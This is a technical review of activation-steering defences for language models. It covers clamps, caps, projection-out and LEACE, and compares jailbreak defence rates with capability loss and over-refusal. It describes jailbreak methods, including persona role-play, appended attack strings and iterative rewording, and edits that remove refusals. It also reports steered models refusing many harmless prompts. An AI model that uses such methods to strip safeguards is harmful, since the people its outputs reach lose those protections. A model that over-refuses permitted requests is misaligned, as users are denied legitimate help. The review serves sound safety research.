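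An automatic search chose the layers and constants. Its objective gave a weight of 0.8 to the defence rate and 0.2 to editing as few layers as possible, with no term for general ability or over-refusal. The search settled mainly on low and middle layers: 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B, 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2, 11 and 14 in Vicuna-13B, and 5 and 14 in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers take this as confirmation that jailbreaks act in those layers, but the support is weaker than it looks because the search began with layers 2 and 12 switched on and, for Llama 2, ended there too.

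The main result is an average defence rate of over 98% with less than 2% effect on general ability. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2025), the conference version, repeats both figures in its abstract. The 98% is consistent with the results for Llama 2, which already resisted the four attacks 73.5% of the time on average with no defence. On Vicuna-7B, which had no extra safety training, a larger test with 520 harmful requests gave an average of 86.5%, up from 51.7%, but the rate against one attack, AutoDAN, was only 20.8%. The researchers suggest that the defence depends on existing safety training, which seems right.

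A response counted as a successful defence if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a model that refuses everything would score 100%. After the edit, all the jailbreak activations fell inside a ball drawn around the harmful ones, compared with under 40% before. This comparison has a similar gap because it covers only jailbreaks. Squeezing every coordinate towards a common value might well pull harmless prompts into the same ball.

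The evidence on ability comes from one model, Vicuna-7B, and one benchmark, Just-Eval, which has 1,000 instructions covering reasoning, mathematics, coding and other tasks. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The average rose from 3.279 to 3.332, so the "less than 2%" is a small gain, and probably noise. A model that had started refusing ordinary instructions would most likely have lost marks for helpfulness. But grades for style and helpfulness are an imprecise way to detect lost accuracy, and Gao and colleagues report no over-refusal test such as XSTest.

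One possible reason for the small capability loss is that the researchers define an activation as the vector for the prompt's last token. If the edit changes only that vector, it misses the unusually large activations on the first token, and applying a restriction this strong to every token could do far more damage.

### A later rival, and the missing test of norm caps

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits what one layer adds to the residual stream instead of limiting the stream itself. It multiplies the layer's update on recent tokens by a number ω between −1 and 1, and lowers ω when attention stays more diffuse than it was while the model processed the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defence rate across seven attacks rose from 38.1% to 97.0%, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. A judge preferred the defended model's general answers 50.5% of the time, so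 there was no visible loss. On Gemma 3 4B, the defence rate reached only 63.3%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. The seven rival methods in the main comparison don't include Activation Boundary Defense, so the paper doesn't replicate that method's results.

The ablations are more informative about size limits than the headline figures. When the researchers stopped ω from going below zero, so that the method could shrink the update but not reverse it, the defence rate was 41.7%, hardly better than with no defence. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reversing the update, which is a large edit. If the update has length 10, setting ω to −1 keeps its length at 10 but moves the activation 20 away from where it would otherwise have been. The timing of the edit matters just as much. Without the comparison to the prompt's own baseline, the defence rate stayed at 93.7%,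 but the model refused 77.8% of harmless requests.

None of these studies tests a pure norm cap as a safety measure on a trained language model, so there is almost no direct evidence for or against one. The effects described here are inferred from the arithmetic of normalisation. A cap at the end of the network does nothing. Earlier in the network, a cap set above ordinary activation lengths would act mainly on spikes. In Llama 2 13B, the first token's activation has a length of about 1,490, so a cap of 100 would shrink its larger spike from 1,264 to 85. If the late blocks still added the opposite value that normally cancels the spike, they would leave a spike of about 1,180 with the wrong sign. Only the last layer or so would receive it, so the harm might be slight. A lower cap would also shrink the activations of ordinary tokens and give later layers more weight on all of them, whether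 or not the request was dangerous.

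## Clamping a feature and capping an axis

Researchers have tested limits along a chosen direction much more thoroughly than limits on size, but the two most detailed experiments had opposite results. O'Brien and colleagues clamped one refusal feature in a small model, which lost much of its general ability. Lu and colleagues kept one component from falling below a minimum in two much larger models and found no loss across four benchmarks. Both teams wanted the model to comply less often with dangerous requests. The experiments also differ in depth, model size, direction and how the researchers chose their settings, so they don't establish that caps are safe and clamps are not.

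### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues started with the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens when Phi-3 Mini refused to write a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many framed as hypotheticals or role-play. Feature 22373 produced the most refusals of unsafe prompts, so they used it for the main experiments.

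An autoencoder that describes each activation with only 32 features can't rebuild it exactly. If the team had passed on only the rebuilt activation, the model would have lost whatever the autoencoder missed on every token, and the team couldn't have separated this loss from the effect of the clamp. Adding the reconstruction error back avoids this, because without a clamp the sum equals the original activation. Adding it back made little difference here. When the model ran on only the rebuilt activations with no clamp, its MMLU score fell only from 68.8% to 66.5%, and its GSM8K score rose from 82.5% to 85.7%. The damage in the table below therefore comes from the clamp.

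| | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the clamp at 12 removed three quarters of the model's margin over chance. Refusals can't explain this, because O'Brien and colleagues found none among the benchmark answers. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and not only in subjects that might sound dangerous. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 was an especially poor tradeoff, since it added 5 points to the refusal rate for unsafe prompts but lowered MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34.

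### Weaker clamps and other features

Feature 22373 was a questionable choice. In the search, the unclamped model refused 58% of unsafe prompts and 6% of safe ones, a gap of 52 points. Clamping feature 22373 shrank the gap to 32 points, because refusals of safe prompts rose more than refusals of unsafe ones. Clamping the runner-up, feature 20528, widened the gap to 66 points. Selecting for the widest gap, rather than the most refusals, would have favored feature 20528.

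The strength of the edit matters at least as much. The autoencoder's feature directions have length 1, so clamping a feature to 12 on a token where it is inactive adds a vector of length 12. The next table orders the Phi-3 Mini results by the length of the added vector, calculated on the assumption that the two features were inactive and their directions are perpendicular. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

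| Clamped feature | Value | Length of push | MMLU loss | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 5.7 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Both | 5 | 7.1 | 4.6 | −1.2 |
| Both | 6 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| 22373 | 10 | 10 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| 20528 | 12 | 12 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| 22373 | 12 | 12 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Both | 12 | 17 | 42.8 | 74.2 |

The drop in MMLU score grows steadily with the length of the push. It also depends on the direction, since pushing along feature 22373 lowered the score about three times as much as pushing the same length along feature 20528.

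Weak clamps can still protect against some attacks. One family of attacks appends a computer-generated string to a harmful request to make the model more likely to comply. Clamping both features at 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 13%. O'Brien and colleagues generated the strings without the clamp in place, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. They also give no over-refusal rate for these settings. Weak clamps did little against a second attack, in which another language model keeps rewording the request. Clamping feature 22373 at 6 reduced that attack's success rate from 91% to 82%.

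The team also amplified a feature for Western philosophy to test whether refusal features are unusually harmful to clamp. Benchmark accuracy could fall further than it did with the refusal feature. The model brought Kant into an answer about cancelling a phone subscription and credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage is evidently not specific to safety features.

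Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with a sharper cliff. Clamping its better refusal feature to 1 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 68%, cost one point on MMLU and improved GSM8K by five. At 2.5 the refusal rate was 80% and GSM8K had dropped from 79% to 61%. At 3 the refusal rate was 82%, barely higher, but GSM8K had collapsed to 7%, while MMLU still stood at 53%. GSM8K requires the model to write out its working, so one plausible reason is that small errors compound over a long answer. (The paper's main table puts over-refusal on XSTest at 60.65% for the clamp at 2.5. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the GSM8K score is the same number and the appendix gives 8%.)

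O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying feature 22373 instead of fixing its value. They applied the multiplier to the encoder's raw value, before the step that keeps only the 32 largest values. A factor of 100 left the benchmark scores unchanged. Factors from 250 to 1,000 raised refusals much as the clamp had, and MMLU fell sharply above 500. If multiplying by several hundred has about the same effect as clamping to 10 or 12, the raw value on this text is probably a few hundredths, and the clamp would hold the feature at hundreds of times its usual level.

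The team saw similar side effects with attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads give extra weight to a safety instruction in the prompt. With 64 heads steered, the model refused 92% of unsafe prompts, about as many as with the clamp at 10. It scored 56% on MMLU and 69% on GSM8K, also close to the clamp's results, and refused more of the safe prompts. The instruction alone left both benchmark scores within about a point of the baseline but raised refusals of unsafe prompts only to 70%. The two edits work differently but lowered accuracy by about the same amount when they raised the refusal rate equally high, which suggests that much of the damage comes from how strongly an edit pushes the model to refuse.

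Turning off the clamp when a separate classifier judged a prompt safe kept much of the benefit and avoided much of the loss on benchmarks. This version refused 86% of unsafe prompts, compared with 96% under the constant clamp. The classifier came from the makers of WildGuard, so it may perform worse on prompts from other sources.

### A reported gain in both safety and usefulness

In *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, Bhargav and Zhu (2025) argue that better feature selection can remove the trade-off. They ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through Llama-3 8B and scored all 65,536 features of an autoencoder at layer 25. A feature scored highly if its value differed greatly and consistently between the two kinds of prompt. They then suppressed features that were more active on harmful prompts or amplified those more active on harmless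 ones.

In their abstract, Bhargav and Zhu report an 18.9% improvement in safety together with an 11.1% improvement in usefulness. Both figures are for feature 35831, but in their results section they report them at different strengths. The safety score, from a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, reached 118.9 at strength −2 (the unedited model is set to 100). The usefulness score, from a benchmark that compares answers with those of a strong reference model, reached 111.1 at strength 4, presumably −4, since they applied only negative strengths to this feature. The text never gives both scores for one setting, so it doesn't show that any single setting produces both gains.

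Two other features showed the usual trade-off. At full strength, one raised safety by 9% and cut usefulness by 16%, and the other raised safety by 10% and cut usefulness by 26%. Bhargav and Zhu also chose a control feature with no apparent link to safety but give no results for it, so the effect of an irrelevant feature on the scores is unknown. Because the scores are relative, a gain can look larger than it is. For example, a model that won 20% of its comparisons would need only 2.2 percentage points more for an 11% gain.

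The experiment also doesn't directly contradict the Phi-3 Mini results. Bhargav and Zhu added a multiple of the feature's direction instead of clamping the feature, worked at a much later layer, and ran no separate test of knowledge or mathematics. Their method may well find better features than using a single refused prompt, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same model.

### The Assistant Axis

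Lu and colleagues studied how chat models can slip from their default character, a helpful assistant, into other characters. Some jailbreaks exploit this by telling the model to play someone who would gladly help with a crime. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that measures how far it has moved from its default character.

A separate language model generated 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and five prompts for each. The model under study answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, and a judge model discarded answers that didn't express the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining answers gave vectors for each role. The *Assistant Axis* at a given layer is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average for roles the model played fully. A high component along the axis means the model is behaving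 as it usually does.

In conversation, the component along the axis stayed high during coding tasks, technical questions and requests for edits. It fell when simulated users confided in the model about emotional problems or pressed it to describe its own inner life. In a separate test, the model was more likely to answer a harmful question if the component had been low on the previous turn.

The cap sets a minimum for this component at several adjacent layers. Lu and colleagues took four candidate thresholds from the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 912,000 sample projections. They also varied the position of the band of layers and tested widths of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best settings used the 25th percentile in both models, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

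With these settings, harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary of the research gives a figure of roughly 50%. Performance did not drop on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K or EQ-Bench (emotional understanding). Before any edit, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across three models, so a 60% cut would leave success rates between 26% and 35%. The same questions without a jailbreak drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

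### Testing the finding of no loss

Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and four benchmarks on which they report results. This hardly affects the finding on harm, because a drop of nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts is far too large to be luck. It matters more for the finding of no loss in ability, because picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky settings. If the noise in the total score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 equally good, independent settings will look about 3.7 points better than it is. The true bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring settings resemble each other and the choice also depended on harm. The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with the chosen cap, but this tested its effect on harm, not on ability.

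They also added up the changes on the four benchmarks to compare settings, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. Small differences are also hard to interpret, because scores dropped by a consistent 2–3% when the team switched to faster software for a follow-up experiment. The result is good evidence against damage on the scale seen in Phi-3 Mini, but a loss of a few percent could have gone unnoticed.

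#### How often the floor acts

The cap sets a floor near the assistant's average value on the axis, so it probably raises the activation on about half of ordinary tokens. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of the cap as a light touch that acts only when activations leave their normal range. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the floor acts, although this would have been easy to count.

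The 25th percentile is puzzling because the assistant's average should lie well above it. The axis points from role-play towards the assistant, so by construction the assistant's average is higher than the average for roles that the model played fully, and the sample consists largely of answers in character. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted percentiles from the assistant end, in which case about three quarters of the sample falls below the floor. In the notes to their code, Lu and colleagues describe capping as preventing activations from exceeding a threshold, which would fit an axis pointing the other way. Anyone who rebuilds the cap from the published formula should check which end the percentile is counted from, because a floor at the 25th percentile from the low end would be much weaker.

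#### What the benchmarks leave out

Three of the four benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks that keep the model close to its default character, so they test the cap where it makes the smallest corrections. The corrections should be larger in conversations that pull the component down, but apart from EQ-Bench, which has 171 questions, the benchmarks hardly cover such conversations.

Role-play and fiction are the most obvious gap. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular author's voice lowered the component, so the floor would work against those requests. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis only for measurement, reports that some features move the model away from the assistant in both role-play and storytelling. This suggests that the two rely partly on the same mechanisms, so a cap aimed at harmful personas could make a model worse at fiction in general.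 In one replayed conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in inside information, but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. It is unknown whether it could still write a convincing villain.

The researchers also did not test for over-refusal or measure calibration. When they steered models towards the assistant by addition, some models refused slightly more jailbreak prompts, so a capped model might also refuse more harmless requests. Coding is less of a concern because the component along the axis stayed high in coding conversations, but they did not run a coding benchmark to confirm this.

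Reasoning is a more serious omission for current models. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and their published code notes recommend turning reasoning off. A chain of several thousand tokens has many more points at which the floor could change a step. Reasoning text also differs from a normal reply, so a threshold taken from replies may be wrong for it.

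### Evidence since then

Later researchers have used the axis more than they have retested the cap. The closest to a replication is *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which uses Qwen 3 32B and the same eight layers. It reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. The study measures how far each language's average default activation lies above or below the English floor. Where the average is below the floor, the cap would raise the activation of a typical reply in that language even when the model is behaving normally. An operator would need to calibrate the cap separately for each language, and perhaps for other kinds of text that differ as much from English chat.

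Evidence from other kinds of steering supports the worry about reusing the same benchmarks. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards seven behaviours by addition, and kept only settings that lost no more than a fixed 1, 3 or 5 points on a protected set of benchmarks. Some of these settings still damaged abilities outside that set. Raj didn't test caps, but Lu and colleagues chose their settings in a similar way, so their results on four benchmarks don't show whether capping damaged unmeasured abilities.

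### Why the two experiments differ

If feature 22373 in Phi-3 Mini is close to zero on ordinary text, a one-sided limit with a floor at 12 would have raised it to 12 on nearly every token, exactly as the clamp did, and would have been almost as destructive. So although a cap leaves many tokens alone and a clamp changes all of them, that difference can't account for the damage in this model.

The distance between the limit and ordinary values explains more of the capability loss. The floor on the Assistant Axis stays near the model's ordinary values, whereas the clamp in Phi-3 Mini forces a feature far outside its usual range. Damage also rises steadily the further activations are pushed, which fits this explanation.

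*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides the best further evidence. It tests StTP, a method that acts on tokens whose component falls below a decision boundary, on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models that Lu and colleagues capped. StTP largely preserved the model's abilities when used to increase compassion, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points when used to increase honesty, because neutral text fell below the boundary and the method corrected tokens that needed no correction. A one-sided edit is therefore not always safe. The floor on the Assistant Axis probably acts often too, but if it is near the average for ordinary tokens, most of its corrections should be small.

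This result is also evidence against model size as the main explanation. Phi-3 Mini has about 4 billion parameters, and a larger model may well have more spare capacity to absorb a disturbance, but the model with 70 billion parameters still lost accuracy on MMLU. No experiment has applied the same limit to a small and a large model from one family, so size could still play some part.

Depth is harder to rule out as an explanation. O'Brien and colleagues edited the sixth of 32 layers, which leaves most of the network to process the altered activation. They chose that layer because the autoencoder reconstructed activations best there, and they did not compare the side effects of clamping at different depths. Lu and colleagues capped layers between roughly 70% and 90% of the way through the model, after much of its processing is complete. However, editing two of Bhargav and Zhu's features reduced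 usefulness even at layer 25 of 32.

The choice of direction matters. Feature 20528 did much less damage than feature 22373 at the same strength. Lu and colleagues also tried capping along the main axis of variation among their roles, which has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the Assistant Axis at every layer. This was less effective against jailbreaks in both models than capping along the Assistant Axis. The Assistant Axis may be a cleaner direction than a feature picked from one refusal because it is averaged over many roles and questions, but the two also represent different things. A model can answer a mathematics question while staying in character as a helpful assistant, but not while refusing.

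A clamp that set the component along the Assistant Axis to the assistant's average would raise low values, as the floor does, but also lower high ones. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of limiting values on only one side. Lu and colleagues report no such test. They also give no benchmark scores for steering by adding a constant along the axis, so no direct comparison supports the claim that capping preserves ability better than steering.

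The contrast also comes partly from how each team chose its main result. O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature that produced the most refusals and then measured the loss of ability, while Lu and colleagues searched for the best compromise between reducing harm and preserving ability. The Phi-3 Mini data include a similar compromise. With both features clamped to 4, attacks with appended strings succeeded 76% less often, while the MMLU score fell by 3 points and the GSM8K score rose by 2. If O'Brien and colleagues had led with that setting, the clamp would have looked much more like the cap, although the 76% isn't directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' reduction of nearly 60%, which was for persona-based jailbreaks.

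## Projecting a direction out

Projecting out a direction can also reduce a model's capabilities, though it seems gentler than the clamp on Phi-3 Mini because it removes a feature instead of forcing it far above its usual level. The claim in its favour is that it removes the target behaviour and leaves everything else intact. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that deleting a refusal direction had minimal impact on general capabilities. But in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found relative losses of typically 5–30% on benign reasoning tests after this kind of edit to models that write out their reasoning.

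### What deletion guarantees

Projecting out a direction v removes the activation's entire component along v at the point of the edit, for every input. But the concept that v represents can still be encoded elsewhere in the activation.

One reason is that v is only an estimate. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), two estimates of the same direction, each fitted to half of the data, had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Projecting one out would leave √(1 − 0.82²), or 57%, of the other's length.

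Later layers can also rebuild what an edit deleted, so to stop answers from derailing, the same study removed the direction at all 80 layers of its model. In one test of 50 answers, 14 stopped derailing and 2 started, leaving 9 derailed answers. In a second test, 18 stopped and none started, leaving 5. Deleting a random direction instead had no clear effect on derailing but changed the text of 42 answers in one test and 44 in the other, so a behaviour score can stay about the same even when most answers change.

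### LEACE and the smallest sufficient edit

*Concept erasure* is the removal of information about a concept from activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear predictor. A linear predictor multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results.

Their central theorem is that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. "Better" means a lower average loss under any convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. With a convex loss, variation in scores within a class can only raise the average loss, so a linear predictor does no better on the real activations than it would if each one were replaced by its class average. If the class averages are all equal, the predictor would then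 give every input the same scores, which is a constant guess.

LEACE rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, deletes the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, this reduces to

h′ = h − [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / vᵀΣ⁻¹v] v

where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and v is the unit vector along the difference between the two class averages. Like projection-out, this moves the activation along v. The two edits differ in how far they move it.

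Suppose an activation h has two entries, each with variance 4, and their covariance is 3. Let v = (1, 0), and let the average component along v be 4. LEACE then subtracts (h₁ − 4) − 0.75(h₂ − μ₂) from the first entry, where μ₂ is the average of the second entry.

| Edit | First entry becomes | Mean squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-out | 0 | 20 |
| Re-centred projection-out | μ₁ | 4 |
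| LEACE | μ₁ + 0.75(h₂ − μ₂) | 1.75 |

All three edits make the class averages equal, so linear predictors can't detect the concept. LEACE moves the activations least because it keeps the part of the first entry that the second entry predicts. A component along v therefore remains, but its average is the same for both classes. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that plain projection-out is identical to LEACE when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions, so plain projection-out usually moves them further than necessary.

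The guarantee is limited because classes with equal averages can still have different distributions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help to rank examples after the averages match. Suppose a component is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but if the classes are equally common, a rule that guesses the second class when the component is negative and the first class otherwise is right 87.5% of the time. The layers of a language model are not linear and could apply a rule like this.

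Hiding a concept more thoroughly requires removing more of the activation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the edit removes more dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. Shrinking a direction hides less than deleting it. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), newly fitted linear probes identified the target with 89.3% balanced accuracy both before and after a filter that only shrank its direction.

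### A small change can do a lot of damage

LEACE moves activations as little as possible, but a model may still depend heavily on what it removes. Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits in order, starting with the first layer, because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, and edits fitted to the unedited model could have left some of the information in place.

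The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older method that also removes the linear information but ignores correlations between entries.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B reduced the typical probability of the correct next byte from 62% to 30%. After the same erasure, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only the frequency of each token. Erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the number of deleted dimensions can't explain the damage. These models probably need part-of-speech information to predict the next word.

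SAL did more damage than LEACE while targeting the same information, which suggests that a smaller edit helps. But even the smallest edit can't preserve abilities that depend on the concept being erased. Erasing gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions from their biographies only from 79.3% to 77.3%, evidently because most of that task doesn't depend on gender.

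An edit can therefore be surgical in the geometric sense, removing one concept while disturbing the activation as little as possible, and still affect behaviour well beyond that concept. Safety concepts could well resemble part of speech more than gender in this respect, because judging whether a request is dangerous also bears on how to answer it.

### SteeringSafety

*SteeringSafety* is the broadest test of the behavioural claim. Siu and colleagues used five methods to edit three main models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They aimed to reduce hallucination, to reduce bias, and to remove refusals as a stress test (though such edits can also remove false refusals). They measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and factuality, and normative judgement.

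Two formulas summarise the results. If y is the unedited score on a dataset and y′ the edited score, both as fractions, then

Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. Raising a target score from 60% to 80% gives an effectiveness of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 100%. Entanglement is the typical size of the side effects, with extra weight on large ones. If one of ten other scores changes by 30 points and the rest don't move, entanglement is 9.5 points, although the average change is 3 points.

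Squaring also removes the sign, so entanglement counts improvements as well as damage. The team therefore split the squared changes into harmful and beneficial parts. Of 990 side effects, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones made up 84.3% of the squared total, so they were also larger on average. The next table gives entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It omits political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

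| Area affected | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | 	target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
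| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Siu and colleagues found that reasoning scores changed by less than 2% whichever behaviour they targeted. But individual social behaviours degraded by up to 76%, and removing refusals lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. The social behaviours were flattering agreement with the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. GPT-4o graded each of these on about 110 prompts, and it agrees only moderately well with human graders, so the team treats the results as trends rather than precise measurements.

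Random fluctuations would help about as often as they hurt, so noise alone would give a harmful share near 50%. The 99% share for social behaviour after removing refusals is hard to attribute to chance, but the 52% share for hallucination after reducing bias could be mostly noise.

Edits with benign aims also had side effects, and their gains were often modest. Edits against hallucinations unsupported by any source had little effect in Gemma or Qwen, though two forms of addition improved Llama's accuracy by roughly half. Edits against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text worked better, but they shifted political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Across all the hallucination experiments, political shifts reached 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

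Bias edits always closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, but they changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. In an extra experiment on Llama, two methods that improved moral judgement also increased both kinds of bias.

### Deletion, re-centred deletion and addition

Two of the five methods, plain projection-out and the version re-centred on the benign average, delete a component. The other three add a multiple of a direction. One takes the direction from the difference between average activations on two-option questions, another from the main axis of variation among activations, and the third from the main axis of variation among differences between random pairs. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement, so higher is better and a negative value means the target behaviour got worse. Each cell lists the values for Gemma, Llama and Qwen in that order.

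| Method | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-out | −0.66, 0.30, 0.49 | 5.22, 5.61, 6.88 |
| Re-centred projection-out | −0.96, 0.33, 1.20 | 2.00, 4.19, 2.15 |
| Addition, average difference | 0.04, 0.79, 0.24 | −0.41, 4.26, −0.05 |
| Addition, main axis | −0.79, 1.76, 0.58 | 1.77, 2.13, 5.31 |
| Addition, random pairs | −0.31, 0.20, 0.92 | 7.05, 1.42, 8.37 |

Plain deletion had better ratios than re-centring for bias in all three models. For hallucination, re-centring was clearly ahead only in Qwen. Re-centring moves benign activations less, which might be expected to improve its ratios, but the comparison doesn't test this cleanly because plain deletion acts at every layer and re-centring at only one. The additions also use different directions from the deletions, and some edit different tokens or layers.

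An edit can also have a high ratio without being very useful. A ratio of 5, for example, could describe an edit that closed 10% of the gap and moved other scores by 2 points. The ratios can also vary widely with model size. For plain deletion on bias, the ratio was −2.75 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.54 in the 3-billion one and 6.88 in the 7-billion one, although Siu and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as stable across model sizes.

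### A filter on divergence, and a gate

These results come from edits that had already passed a safety check. For each candidate edit, the team compared the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions before and after the edit. They discarded it if the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, exceeded 0.1. A change from 50–50 to about 72–28 between two options gives a divergence of roughly 0.1.

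Without the filter, edits aimed at refusal or hallucination were more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. In Gemma, no candidate for plain projection-out of the refusal direction passed the filter, so the main results omit that combination. This is evidence against the claim that the edit is surgical, since plain projection-out disturbed the model's behavior on ordinary instructions too much whichever layer the team took the direction from. The filter also checks probabilities at only one position, so an edit could pass if it left the start of an answer alone but changed what follows.

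The team also tried gating instead of the filter. The gate compares the prompt's activation with a reference vector and applies the edit only if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. For refusal, gating kept entanglement close to its level with the filter. For hallucination, gating was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only slight side effects. In Gemma, gated projection-out cut hallucinations by 54.5% on prompts whose source texts contradict themselves.

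Even with gating, an edit against hallucination made Llama more biased, less moral and more willing to answer harmful requests. For bias, gating did worse than the alternatives. Siu and colleagues explain that bias questions resemble the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, so the gate opened too often.

The paper's calibration scores fit this explanation poorly. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect gate, averaged about 0.90 across methods and models for implicit bias, but only 0.83 for unsupported hallucinations, where gating worked better. Perhaps the gate could tell bias questions from ordinary instructions but not from the other multiple-choice questions in the benchmark.

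### Why reasoning scores barely moved

This benchmark tests "reasoning" by having the model answer each multiple-choice question with a single token, the letter of its choice, without working through the problem first. Even a large disturbance can leave that letter unchanged, since an edit can change the model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports that edits which moved MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points changed up to 88% of ordinary free-form answers. A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, but we can't tell from the multiple-choice score whether it is.

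Multiple-choice tests may miss many side effects because a single-letter answer can't show them. When Ong and colleagues steered by adding directions to activations, a single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects, and it mostly reflected how elaborate or terse the answers were.

Some of the reasoning tests also left little room for scores to fall. Siu and colleagues added a long-document test with four options per question, on which no edit changed the score by more than 6.1 points. But before editing, Llama and the smallest Qwen both scored 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so an edit could hardly have lowered their scores.

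Multiple-choice results can also mislead about the target behaviour. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering towards sycophancy did not increase it on two-option questions but clearly increased it in open-ended answers. Raj found that in 12 of 288 matched sets of open-ended answers, at least one answer was unfinished at a limit of 4,096 tokens, a failure that a one-letter test cannot reveal.

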